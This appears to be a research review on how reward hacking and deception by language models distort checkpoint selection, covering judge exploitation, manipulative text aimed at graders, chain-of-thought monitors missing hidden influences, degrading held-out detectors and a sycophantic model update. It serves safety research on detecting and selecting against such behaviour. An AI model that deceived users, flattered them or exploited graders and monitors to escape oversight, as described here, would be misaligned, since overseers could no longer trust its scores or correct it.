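Undetected deception grows when lies become more convincing, even if the deception rate stays level. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a test that separately measures how often a model deceives and how convincing its lies are. A language model playing a customer-service agent first answers a neutral question about what a customer is owed, such as a refund to their original card. The test scores only the cases it gets right, so a later denial of the refund is unlikely to be due to ignorance. The agent then receives a private business reason to refuse, but no instruction to lie, and talks to a simulated customer who may accept its claims or check them against the policy.

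The test's deception rate is the share of these dialogues that contain a lie, averaged so that each kind of business counts equally. Its detection rate is the share of lies that the customer catches. These two rates are *d* and *q* in the score formula, with the customer in place of the judge. A third measure, lie success, is usually the share of lies that go unnoticed and leave the customer without what they are owed.

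The researchers then used the test to train models. Fine-tuning for honesty made models lie less often. Fine-tuning graded on deception didn't measurably increase how often models lied when they had a business reason to, but it did make their lies more successful in control dialogues without that incentive. A developer who tracked only how often models lied under the incentive could have concluded that this training was harmless.

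The frequency and success results come from different dialogues, so multiplying them wouldn't give a rate of undetected deception. The success rate also counts only dialogues in which the agent lied. There may be few of those, so the paper treats small differences between individual conditions as descriptive.

Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, measured how often a monitor detected unstated influences on a model's decisions across checkpoints of one training run. The model wrote code and could choose which software library to use. The researchers then added a passing remark to the prompt, such as a concern about how a library treats its contributors, and recorded whether the model switched libraries. For each switch, the monitor, a second language model, was given the remark and had to decide from the first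 model's written reasoning whether the remark had influenced the choice.

In an appendix, they apply this test to checkpoints that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Before reinforcement learning, the monitor detected the influence in 75% of switches for OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model. The rate was still 75% at step 20, then 42% at step 100, 50% at step 480, 33% at step 1,000 and 25% at step 1,200.

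OLMo also switched libraries less often as training went on, in 41% of attempts at the start and 22% at the end. But the share of all attempts with an undetected influence, calculated by multiplying the switch rate by the share of switches the monitor missed, rose from about 10% to about 16%. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the fewest switches would have picked step 1,000, where the undetected share was about 13%, still higher than at the start.

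The evidence for this trend is weak. Duzan and Cooper Stickland call it suggestive because each checkpoint has only a small sample, and they warn that learning to hack rewards may have little to do with the kind of influence they tested. A larger model, GPT-OSS, showed no such decline. Detection stayed between 88% and 94% across checkpoints, and the undetected share fell from about 9% to about 5%. A model that follows a passing remark without mentioning it also isn't necessarily lying. The OLMo figures show how undetected cases of a behaviour could increase while the behaviour itself becomes rarer, but not how often that happens with deception.

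### If the verifier were learning too

None of these runs is a prover-verifier cycle. In the logic puzzles, the checker followed the same rules throughout, so the dips came from the mix of puzzles and the model's own improvement, even in the run where honesty fell twice. OpenAI's run was capabilities training, not a prover-verifier game. Debate does have an opponent that learns, but Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycling in it.

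The puzzle experiments do suggest what a learning verifier could change. Suppose it caught a fraction *q* of bluffs and paid nothing for them. A bluff would then earn *b*(1−*q*) on average, and the ratio that decides the direction of training, once *κ* has faded, would become

$$\frac{pr}{b\,(1-q)}$$

At a ratio of 0.80, every checked run on these puzzles collapsed to complete bluffing. Catching a quarter of the bluffs would raise the ratio to 1.07, within the range where runs did not collapse.

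However, the verifier would have to improve before honest answers became too rare. A training step can favour honesty over bluffing only if a group of answers contains both. If the model still gives the honest verdict in 3% of its answers, about a fifth of groups of eight contain at least one honest answer. At 0.1%, fewer than one group in a hundred does. In all the other groups, every answer is a bluff, and the model learns only from which bluffs the verifier caught and which it missed. A stricter verifier introduced this late would mostly train the model to bluff more convincingly. The run would then not return to honesty, and its only honest checkpoints would be those from before the collapse.

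## Do judge scores track correct answers during a run?

Few researchers have measured deception throughout a training run, but several have measured accuracy, which is the next best way to test choosing checkpoints by judge score. If the checkpoints that get more answers accepted by the judge also get more answers right, the highest-scoring checkpoint is a reasonable choice. This holds in some recorded runs. In others, the score kept rising after accuracy had started to fall, and in one run the score probably fell while accuracy rose.

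### The single-player runs at Google DeepMind

The most detailed record comes from Kenton and colleagues, who trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths questions, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the frozen judge. The judge solves 66.7% of the test questions on its own. The model in training starts slightly below that level and soon passes it, so for most of the run the judge is weaker than the model it grades.

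The researchers compared debate with two other ways of training. The single-player baseline has no critic, so the judge sees only the model's solution. The other method replaces the judge with a program that compares the final answer with a reference answer, which gives a rough upper limit on how well a judge-based method could do. In debate and the single-player baseline, the judge gives eight independent verdicts on each solution, and the proposer's reward is the share of verdicts in the proposer's favour.

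| Training method | Runs | Peak accuracy on test questions | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single player with a judge | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Debate | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Reference answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The single-player peak is 4.7 percentage points below the peak with reference answers, and debate recovers 2.1 of those points, or about 45%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate's peak is higher than the single-player peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge this is overconfident, because the calculation treats several answers to the same question as independent.

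The single-player model's accuracy peaked early, then declined while the judge's reward kept rising, so a developer who kept the highest-scoring checkpoint would get one from long after the peak. Kenton and colleagues plot the decline but don't state a final accuracy, so the size of the loss can't be calculated from their published numbers. The developer also couldn't identify the checkpoint with the peak accuracy of 72.6%, because the researchers found it using reference answers that the developer wouldn't have.

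However, choosing a checkpoint by score would have done little or no more harm than keeping the last one, which a developer who ignored the judge would probably have done by default. The reward kept rising, so the highest-scoring checkpoint was at or near the end of the run.

Kenton and colleagues report that the model learned to exploit the judge in every single-player set-up they tried, whereas two of Zhou's five Gemma runs showed no such exploitation. Kenton's group suspects that a model optimised strongly against any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, will find that source's flaws unless something in the training prevents it.

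### How a score can rise while accuracy falls

Let *A* be a checkpoint's accuracy. As in the correction formula of Lee and colleagues, *a* is the rate at which the judge accepts correct answers and *b* is the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. The score is then

$$S = aA + (1-b)(1-A)$$

and a small change in the score between two checkpoints is approximately

$$\Delta S \approx (a+b-1)\,\Delta A + A\,\Delta a - (1-A)\,\Delta b$$

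The judge score can rise because the model gets more answers right, but it can also rise without the checkpoint getting better, if the judge accepts a larger share of the right answers or a larger share of the wrong ones.

Suppose, with made-up rates, that the judge accepts 95% of correct answers throughout. At the peak, accuracy is 73% and the judge rejects 60% of wrong answers, which gives a score of 0.80. Later, accuracy drops to 68% and the judge rejects only 25% of wrong answers. The score rises to 0.89, and accepted wrong answers grow from 11% to 24% of all answers.

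Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. In the same notation, it is

$$\text{MCC} = (a+b-1)\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{S(1-S)}}$$

In the made-up example, the coefficient falls from 0.61 to 0.29. It also fell steadily in the real single-player runs, and the researchers use such a fall as their measure of reward hacking. As long as the coefficient stays above zero, the judge still accepts right answers more often than wrong ones from the same checkpoint. Its verdicts can therefore remain useful for comparing answers from one checkpoint even after its scores have become misleading for comparing checkpoints.

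Over the single-player runs, the judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Its weights never changed, so the decline must have come from the answers it was given.

Scoring the checkpoints on new questions didn't expose the problem, and a further experiment may explain why. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training set to a fifth of its size, the model trained on reference answers did much better on its training questions than on new ones. The model trained with the judge had a much smaller gap in reward. They suggest that a judge makes similar errors on many questions, while a mathematical skill helps only with some. If they are right, skill at persuading the judge carries over to new questions more easily than skill at solving them.

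### Accepted errors and deliberate ones

An accepted wrong answer is only a proxy for deception, as an example from the second half of a single-player run shows. Nine letters arrive in numerical order during the day, and a secretary types them from the top of a pile. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary could type whatever remains.

The model assumed that letter 9 is always the first letter typed after lunch, so it counted only the ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain and answered 2⁷ = 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or may receive it after typing some of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and adding these up over all 128 sets gives 704. The judge repeated the model's reasoning and accepted the answer. The model wrote many times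 that its logic was sound, but nothing in the solution shows that it knew it had miscounted.

Other behaviour in these runs is harder to explain as a mistake. Kenton and colleagues describe manipulative text that was aimed at the judge's verdict and irrelevant to the maths. It appeared in about 90% of answers by the time training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Such text can accompany a correct answer, so its frequency isn't a deception rate either. But few of the later checkpoints were free of it, which limits what any selection rule could achieve.

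The researchers also tried starting with a model prompted to reach a wrong answer and hide the mistake from the judge. At first the model obeyed, sometimes so clumsily that it mentioned the instruction in its solution. Training then brought it to about the same peak accuracy as a model with the ordinary prompt. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than disguising an error.

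During that stretch of training, the score and honesty rose together, so a developer who chose the highest-scoring checkpoint would have avoided the early, deceptive ones. This is good evidence that a judge's score doesn't always favour lies, although Kenton and colleagues call it a relatively mild test, since a model may follow an instruction to deceive without having learned to deceive. The benefit also didn't last in the single-player runs. With a weakened judge, the model stopped following the instruction to deceive over about the first 20% of training, then mostly learned to exploit the judge.

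### Debate and the cross-play test

With a critic, accuracy climbed more slowly, levelled off about 40% of the way through training, and stayed there. The judge's reward rose less than in the single-player runs, and its verdicts stayed closely related to the truth for much longer. A developer who chose the top-scoring checkpoint from the later part of such a run would lose little accuracy, because those checkpoints are about equally accurate.

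A flat accuracy curve doesn't prove that the players have settled, and neither does a flat win rate, since the win rates of two players who improve at the same pace won't change. Kenton and colleagues therefore used cross-play, in which a player from one checkpoint plays opponents from others. In a debate run with critiques capped at 100 words, they matched players against opponents from the same point in training and from 5% of training earlier and later.

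Later proposers did better than earlier ones against the same critic until about 40% of the way through the run, and later critics did better than earlier ones against the same proposer until about 25%. After those points, neither player improved consistently, which fits the plateau in accuracy. The researchers saw no clear cycling.

How much this rules out depends on the length of the cycle. In the simplest smooth cycle, each player keeps moving towards whatever beats the other's current strategy. Let *x* and *y* be the two strategies, each swinging between −*r* and *r* a quarter of a cycle apart, and let the proposer's win rate be ½ + *xy*. If a full cycle takes a fraction *P* of the run, a proposer from 5% after a given critic beats that critic more often than a proposer from 5% before it, by an average of

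$$r^2 \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi \times 0.05}{P}\right)$$

With *r* = 0.3, a cycle that lasts 20% of the run produces an average gain of 9 percentage points, and one that lasts 60% produces 4.5. In both cases, the critic shows a matching gain against the proposer. Both players would therefore appear to be improving continually, even though they were only cycling. The absence of consistent improvement after the 40% mark is some evidence against a large cycle of this sort.

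The test would miss other cycles. Noise could hide a slow cycle with small swings, and one that lasts exactly 5% or 10% of the run would leave no trend. The researchers also didn't match late players against much earlier ones, which would have shown directly whether an old strategy had started to work again. And because the judge decides who wins each match, cross-play can show that a player has become better at winning, but not that its answers have become more accurate.

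The debate results also depend on the cap on critiques, since accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without one. Even with the cap, the critic relied partly on emphatic language and trivial objections. Kenton and colleagues would accept a dishonest critic if the proposer's first answer is good, because they would deploy only that answer.

The effect of a weaker judge depended on the number of turns. When the researchers switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its verdicts to fewer than fifty words, ordinary debate became much less robust. Letting the proposer reply to the critic brought accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge. The reply made no difference when the judge was normal.

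The evidence is less clear on whether the critic has to learn. In preliminary runs with a critic that didn't train alongside the proposer, Kenton and colleagues got results similar to the single-player baseline or worse. Arcadia Alignment, by contrast, found little benefit from a stronger critic when selecting among finished solutions. An untrained critic may catch the errors a model already makes, but not those it learns to make during a long run.

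These runs all used the same kind of maths problem, where a flawed step is something specific that a critic can point to. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find persuasive but unsound arguments much harder to recognise on subjective questions.

### When the judge becomes too strict

A smaller debate experiment from 2026 went wrong in the opposite direction. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder questions from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems, and used the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B as the judge. In the longer of their two debate formats, the proposer gives a solution, the critic attacks it, the proposer replies, and the critic responds last.

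The proposer's accuracy on held-out questions rose over the run. But after about 50 training steps, the judge's verdicts matched the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly, and the judge accepted its criticism. When the researchers used the Qwen model itself as the judge, rejections of correct solutions also increased, but more gradually.

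The proposer could keep learning because training again compared each solution's reward with the rest of its group, here eight attempts at the same question. If a harsher critic lowers all eight rewards by the same amount, that comparison doesn't change. But the drop does affect comparisons between checkpoints, because later proposers faced a much harsher critic than early ones.

In a hypothetical run, accuracy rises from 80% to 88%, while the share of correct solutions the judge accepts falls from 90% to 50%. The judge accepts 20% of wrong solutions throughout. The judge score therefore falls from 0.76 to 0.46, and a developer who keeps the highest-scoring checkpoint gets an early one that makes more mistakes than the last. The researchers weren't trying to choose a checkpoint, but their rejection rates probably imply the same problem. Cross-play allows every proposer to face the same critic,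 which would remove much of this distortion.

This evidence is more limited than Google DeepMind's. The plotted results come from a single random seed, and the team says it put more work into the debate prompts than into the single-player ones. Kenton and colleagues point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the questions, and think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise in accuracy may therefore come from the model learning to fit its solutions within that limit.

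It is also odd that a dominant critic did so little damage, since accuracy collapsed at Google DeepMind when the critic won nearly every time. Accuracy and the proposer's reward would both have been low late in that run, so choosing the top score would have correctly selected an earlier checkpoint. The difference may be that the DeepMind critic won too often for the proposer to keep learning. If the judge rejects all eight attempts at a question, they all get the same reward and the proposer learns nothing from them.

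A critic can make a judge harsher on wrong answers without making it harsher on every answer. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested debates on code and logic without training the debaters. Where debate improved the verdicts, it did so mostly by getting judges to stop accepting wrong answers. This depended on whether the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and on whether the judge checked the criticism or simply took the critic's word, as the Llama judge seems to have done.

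### What decides the direction

The training format therefore affects whether the judge score overstates or understates accuracy. A lone model trained against a frozen judge is rewarded for errors the judge misses, which raises the scores of late checkpoints. A critic with the last word is rewarded for getting good answers rejected, which lowers the score. When these two pressures are better balanced, as in the capped debates, the score can stay fairly close to accuracy.

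Whether judge scores track correct answers also depends on the task, as Arcadia Alignment's opposite results on programming questions and puzzles showed. Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, studied question answering in which a model retrieves documents and then writes an answer based on them. Automatic judges often grade such answers without knowing the correct one, for instance by checking whether the documents support the answer. Nagori trained models on simple measures of word overlap that stand in for those judges' criteria, and the models learned to copy text from the documents.

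On questions about medical research, these models answered correctly 21% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the original model. Across twelve retrained models, those that copied more tended to be less accurate (correlation −0.74). A judge that checks whether the documents support a response would rate copied text highly, so ranking the models by its scores could favour some of the least accurate. However, these were separately trained models, not checkpoints of one run, and copying a passage isn't lying. Models also kept their accuracy when they stated their answer before they started copying.

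Nagori also found that RAGAS Faithfulness, an automatic measure, returned no score for 28–41% of the answers from models that copied heavily, compared with 4–7% of the original model's answers to the same questions. If a developer averages only the scores that are returned, a checkpoint's average can rise or fall simply because its most unusual answers are left out.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a failed replication on ICLR Blogposts, provides the clearest reversal. The original experiment gave a model a long story, a question about it and two possible answers, and trained the model to pick one and argue for it. A second model, trained on human preferences, scored the responses, and its scores were used as the reward. The reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly, much as in the single-player maths runs. The replication at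 first got the same result.

The replicating team then noticed that the trained models answered about 98% of the questions with the same letter, A or B. The code had cut the stories so short that, according to a check by GPT-4o, 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer. The reward model was never given the story, so it had no way to recognise a right answer and could reward little except a plausible argument.

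The team next gave both models the full story, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the other changes but removed the full story, accuracy no longer fell, but it stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. They tested only one of the original paper's settings and didn't repeat its study with human judges, so ICLR Blogposts presents this as partial evidence against that paper's findings. The team still considers it plausible that training on human feedback can teach models to mislead.

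The reward rose in all three versions, so choosing by top score would have favoured a late checkpoint in each. That checkpoint would have been slightly worse than the starting model in the original set-up, about the same with the newer model and shortened stories, and far better with the full stories. The developer couldn't have told these cases apart by looking at the reward curve, but could have found the problem by reading a few of the prompts.

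## Does a judge kept out of training correct the choice?

When a held-out judge ranks the checkpoints, tricks that fool only the training judge no longer help a checkpoint get chosen. How much this improves the choice depends on how many mistakes the two judges share.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* suggests training on some imperfect tests of good behaviour and saving the rest for evaluation. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) The essay adds that a test can be more or less held out, because it can fail on the same cases as a test used in training.

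### Train, choose, confirm

Done carefully, the procedure takes three judges:

1. The training judge supplies the reward.
2. The choosing judge scores every checkpoint on new questions, and the developer picks the one with the highest score.
3. The confirming judge scores only that checkpoint and a reference, such as the starting model, on another set of questions.

The choosing judge has blind spots, and a checkpoint that happens to exploit them is more likely to win, so a confirming judge is used to check the choice. A lower score from the confirming judge may only mean that it is harsher, so it should score the starting model too, to show whether the chosen checkpoint keeps its lead.

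If the lead disappears under the confirming judge, the developer would do better to read the answers on which the judges disagree than to try the runner-up, then the next checkpoint, until one passes. Trying checkpoints until one passes would use the confirming judge to make the choice, leaving the developer with nothing to confirm it.

The developer should also retire the choosing judge if training continues from the checkpoint it picked. Each choice among twenty checkpoints can pass on up to 4.3 bits of information about what the judge accepts, so three rounds with the same judge can pass on about 13 bits. The model gradually adapts to that judge, even though the judge never supplies the reward. The confirming judge has given only a yes or a no, which is at most one bit, so it could reasonably do the choosing in the next round while a new judge confirms. Each round then needs a new judge,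 and the supply of judges that really differ is limited.

### Which lies the choosing judge has to catch

In the four-phase cycle, a developer who relies on the training log would choose a checkpoint from phase C, where 70% of answers are lies. A held-out judge that accepts 85% of honest answers and catches 60% of lies in every phase scores A and B at 0.805 and C and D at 0.535. A developer who uses this judge therefore deploys a checkpoint from A or B, which lies in 10% of its answers.

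The held-out judge may catch a smaller share of the lies told in phase C, because the verifier missed them. If it catches a share *q* of them and still catches 60% elsewhere, the score for C is 0.255 + 0.7(1−*q*). If *q* is below about 21%, this score is above 0.805 and the developer picks C again.

A judge's average accuracy doesn't show whether it will pass this test. Here are two made-up judges that both accept 85% of honest answers.

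| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lies caught in phases A, B and D | 95% | 50% |
| Lies caught in phase C | 15% | 50% |
| Correct verdicts over all four phases | 75% | 71% |
| Score for A and B | 0.770 | 0.815 |
| Score for C | 0.850 | 0.605 |
| Checkpoint chosen | C | A or B |

Judge X is right more often, but it misses most of the lies that the training verifier missed, so choosing by its score selects a worse checkpoint.

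The correlation between two judges' errors gives a rough idea of how well one covers for the other. Let the training judge catch a share *q*₁ of all lies and the choosing judge a share *q*₂, and let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors on lies. Of the lies that the training judge misses, the choosing judge catches

$$q_2 - \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{q_1\,q_2\,(1-q_2)}{1-q_1}}$$

If both judges catch 60% of lies, this simplifies to 0.6(1−*ρ*). With independent errors, the choosing judge still catches 60% of the lies that the training judge misses. With a correlation of 0.5 it catches 30%, and with a correlation above about 0.64 it catches less than the 21% threshold.

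The formula treats the lies in phase C as a random sample of those that the training judge misses, but training would favour the lies that this judge misses most reliably. The choosing judge will do better than the formula predicts if those lies work by exploiting a quirk of the training judge, and worse if they would persuade almost any judge.

### How often judges make the same mistakes

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured these correlations by asking models which of two answers was better and comparing their choices with reference labels. Three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right 91–93% of the time on 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Applied to wrong choices instead of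 missed lies, the formula implies that when one of these models is wrong, another is right only about 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

Smaller models with downloadable weights were right only 66% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.07 with those of the leading models. The formula implies that a typical small model is right on about 57% of the pairs that a typical leading model gets wrong. A much less accurate judge can therefore be the more useful second opinion, although 57% isn't far above chance. Both percentages are rough, because they come from averages over several models. The correlations also describe errors on ordinary answers, not on answers from a model trained to fool one of the judges.

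Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. By Hossain and colleagues' measure, *n* judges with an average error correlation of *ρ̄* are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent ones. Ten judges built from five small models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them worth 3.5. The three leading models are worth 1.4. In repeated samples of 100 pairs, a test that treated all the judges' votes as independent found a significant difference between the better and worse answers in 79% of samples. A test that counted each pair once found one in 52%. A developer who pools votes in this way to compare two checkpoints will be too confident about which one is better.

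Choosing a judge from a different company doesn't reliably help. In the same experiment, the average error correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that models from the same developer, or with the same architecture, make more similar errors. But it also found that more accurate models make more similar errors, so this problem may get worse as judges improve.

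A judge with a different design may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. On the errors each decision model was most confident about, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one decision model and 86.5% for the other. If the errors were independent, they would have matched about half the time. Passing a decision model's uncertain cases to a language model therefore improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge.

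Some of this overlap may come from the human labels. On most of the graded scales, all but one of the judges gave lower marks than the human raters, and Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could explain the difference. Two slightly strict judges would then share many "errors" without sharing a weakness that a model could exploit.

### Two judges through a whole run

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tracked scores from a training judge and a stronger judge during the same runs. The researchers trained Qwen models to answer medical and science questions, and GPT-4o mini checked each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the model on separate benchmark questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs about 20 times as much to run, so the researchers could afford it for these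 periodic tests but not for the training reward.

In the medical run with the largest model, the training judge's score and the stronger judge's score rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 percentage points to 44. In the science run, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

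The researchers also counted overclaimed criteria, which the training judge marked as met but the stronger judge rejected. At step 600 these made up 41.5% of criteria in the medical run and 43.4% in the science run. The opposite disagreement affected no more than 2.5% of criteria, so nearly all of the gap between the judges came from the training judge's more lenient grading.

Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by leaving a random share of the criteria out of the reward at each training step, so that no single shortcut would be rewarded every time. The table compares this method with ordinary training for the largest model.

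| Run | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score, steps 400–600 | Average overclaimed criteria, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, all criteria | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medical, about half dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
| Science, all criteria | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, about half dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but had little effect on the peak. The choice of checkpoint mattered more. In the ordinary science run, the best checkpoint scored 17 points above the late average, while dropping criteria raised that average by 7 points. The best scores are slightly inflated because the same judge identified and graded each peak, and each row of the table comes from a single run.

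All of this assumes that the stronger judge is closer to the truth. Yang and colleagues defend this by arguing that a fixed bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down by a constant, which couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. The argument also holds for a judge that makes errors at fixed rates, as long as it accepts good answers more often than bad ones, because its score still rises and falls with quality. So when the two curves move in opposite directions, at least one judge's error rates must have changed.

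The divergence alone doesn't show which judge changed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might also vary with the model's style, and they looked for other evidence. Late answers in the ordinary runs consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every late answer in the science run reached the length limit. This makes it much more likely that the answers got worse than that the stronger judge became harsher.

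*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern with a panel of three judges from different companies. In all four main runs, the training judge's score peaked at or very near the last checkpoint. In the two runs with a weak training judge, the panel's score peaked around the middle of training. By step 450, one of the models from these two runs had lost a quarter of its improvement on a separate medical benchmark. With a strong training judge, the panel's score stayed close to the training judge's, so choosing a checkpoint by the panel's score would have made much less difference.

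However, the panel graded answers against the same rubrics as the training judge. When strong judges compared answers without a rubric, they preferred the starting model to the trained one, even in a run with a strong training judge. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A new judge using the old rubric can't be expected to notice faults the rubric leaves out.

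Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a stopping signal that doesn't require a second judge. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without the rubric. The signal peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run. It costs less than a panel of three leading models, but it depends on the rubric too.

### When the held-out judge is fooled as well

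In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report training runs in which a held-out judge did not detect deception. They taught small judges to imitate a stronger one, trained models on the small judges' scores, and used the stronger judge only to grade the results. When the small judges gave a score straight away, the two judges' scores diverged, as usual. When the small judges reasoned first, the stronger judge's score kept rising too, but the researchers read the answers and found that the models had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing what users asked. One of these models also did very well on a public benchmark that used a different judge.

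A developer who chose a checkpoint with the stronger judge and confirmed the choice with the benchmark would have deployed a misleading checkpoint with some confidence. The stronger judge wasn't fully independent, because the small judges had learned from its written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues didn't train the small judges on that reasoning, the scores diverged again. The benchmark's judge had no part in the training, but OpenAI made both it and the stronger judge, so they may share weaknesses.

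Developers could check for such spillover before relying on a held-out judge. One proposal is to train a model against only one of several methods of detecting misbehaviour, then measure how much worse the others become at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

Researchers at Aether Research tried something close to this in *held out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*. They trained a model on coding tasks where cheating was easy and penalised answers that one detector rated as suspicious. They also tracked detectors that were not used in training, including language models and probes of the model's internal activity. Some of these got worse during training. Strong detectors generally degraded less than weak ones, but the researchers could not have predicted which would get worse together. They used one starting model, one kind of task and small samples, so the individual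 results may not hold in other runs.

The project distinguishes between evading a detector and degrading it. In a made-up example, a judge rates suspicion from 0 to 10 and rejects any answer above 5. Before training, it gives lies an average of 8 and honest answers an average of 2. If the averages drop to 4 and 0, the model has evaded the judge, which now accepts most lies. A lower cut-off would fix this because the ratings still separate lies from honest answers. If both averages end up at 4, with the ratings spread in the same way, the judge has degraded and no cut-off will help. Finding the right cut-off requires labelled answers from each checkpoint, as the correction formula of Lee and colleagues did.

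In these experiments, detectors that got worse tended to do so gradually. Testing them several times during a run therefore gives the developer a better chance of noticing the decline than a single test at the end. But if the developer uses each result to decide whether to continue the run, the held-out detectors gradually become part of the selection. One way around this is to check with one set of detectors during the run and save another for the end.

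Developers can also break the separation by accident. In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, warns that developers can put unintended training pressure on properties meant to be held out in many ways. The damage isn't always large. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* discusses a case at OpenAI in which graders could see models' written reasoning during training. OpenAI's researchers found no easily measured effect on the rewards, and a measure of how well monitors can use that reasoning stayed fairly constant. Redwood considers this moderately strong evidence against serious damage, since it rules out a large and obvious effect.

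### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed several checks, and began withdrawing it within days. According to the company's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

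The user trial was a weaker check than it may have looked. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI's usual measures in such trials include the same kind of ratings. Even if the people in the trial were new to the model, they probably shared the preference for agreeable answers of the users whose ratings had trained it, so in effect the trial did not test the model against a held-out standard. The expert testers, who were applying a different standard, were the ones who noticed that something was wrong.

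OpenAI was deciding whether to release one candidate, not choosing among twenty checkpoints, and a sycophantic answer isn't always deceptive. OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause the problem, so the new reward may explain only part of it. Before the update, the company used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. It has since committed to treating both as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good.

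## Do cross-play and fresh adversaries correct the choice?

A developer who has no independent judge can still use cross-play, which means grading each saved prover with verifiers saved at other points in the run. After the run, the developer can also train a new opponent, called a fresh adversary, against one frozen checkpoint. Cross-play takes little compute, but it can expose only the lies that some saved verifier already catches. A fresh adversary can learn to catch new ones, but training it takes much more compute.

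### Grading every prover with every verifier

In the four-phase cycle, every verifier accepts 85% of honest answers, and the four verifiers catch, in order, 80%, 10%, 5% and 80% of lies. If lies are equally hard to spot in every phase, grading each prover with each verifier gives these scores.

| Prover | Verifier A | Verifier B | Verifier C | Verifier D | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.785 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
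| B | 0.785 | 0.855 | 0.860 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| C | 0.395 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.395 | 0.395 |
| D | 0.395 | 0.885 | 0.920 | 0.395 | 0.395 |

The training log contains only the diagonal, where C scores highest. With the whole table, the developer can choose the prover whose worst score is highest:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i \,\min_j\, S_{ij}$$

where *S* with indices *i* and *j* is the score that verifier *j* gives prover *i*. This rule picks A or B, which lie in 10% of their answers, where the log picked C, which lies in 70%.

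Ranking by average score also works here, because A and B average 0.821 and C and D average 0.649. But the average depends on how many verifiers of each kind the developer saved. If lax verifiers outnumbered strict ones by about nine to one, C would have the higher average. The worst-case rule would still work with only one strict verifier.

One bad verifier can still make the rule pick the wrong prover. Suppose the developer adds a verifier that accepts 30% of honest answers and 60% of lies. It gives A and B 0.33 and gives C and D 0.51. The worst scores are now 0.33 for A and B and 0.395 for C and D, so the rule picks a prover that usually lies. Before building the table, the developer should therefore test each verifier on labelled answers from several checkpoints and keep only those that accept good answers more often than bad ones.

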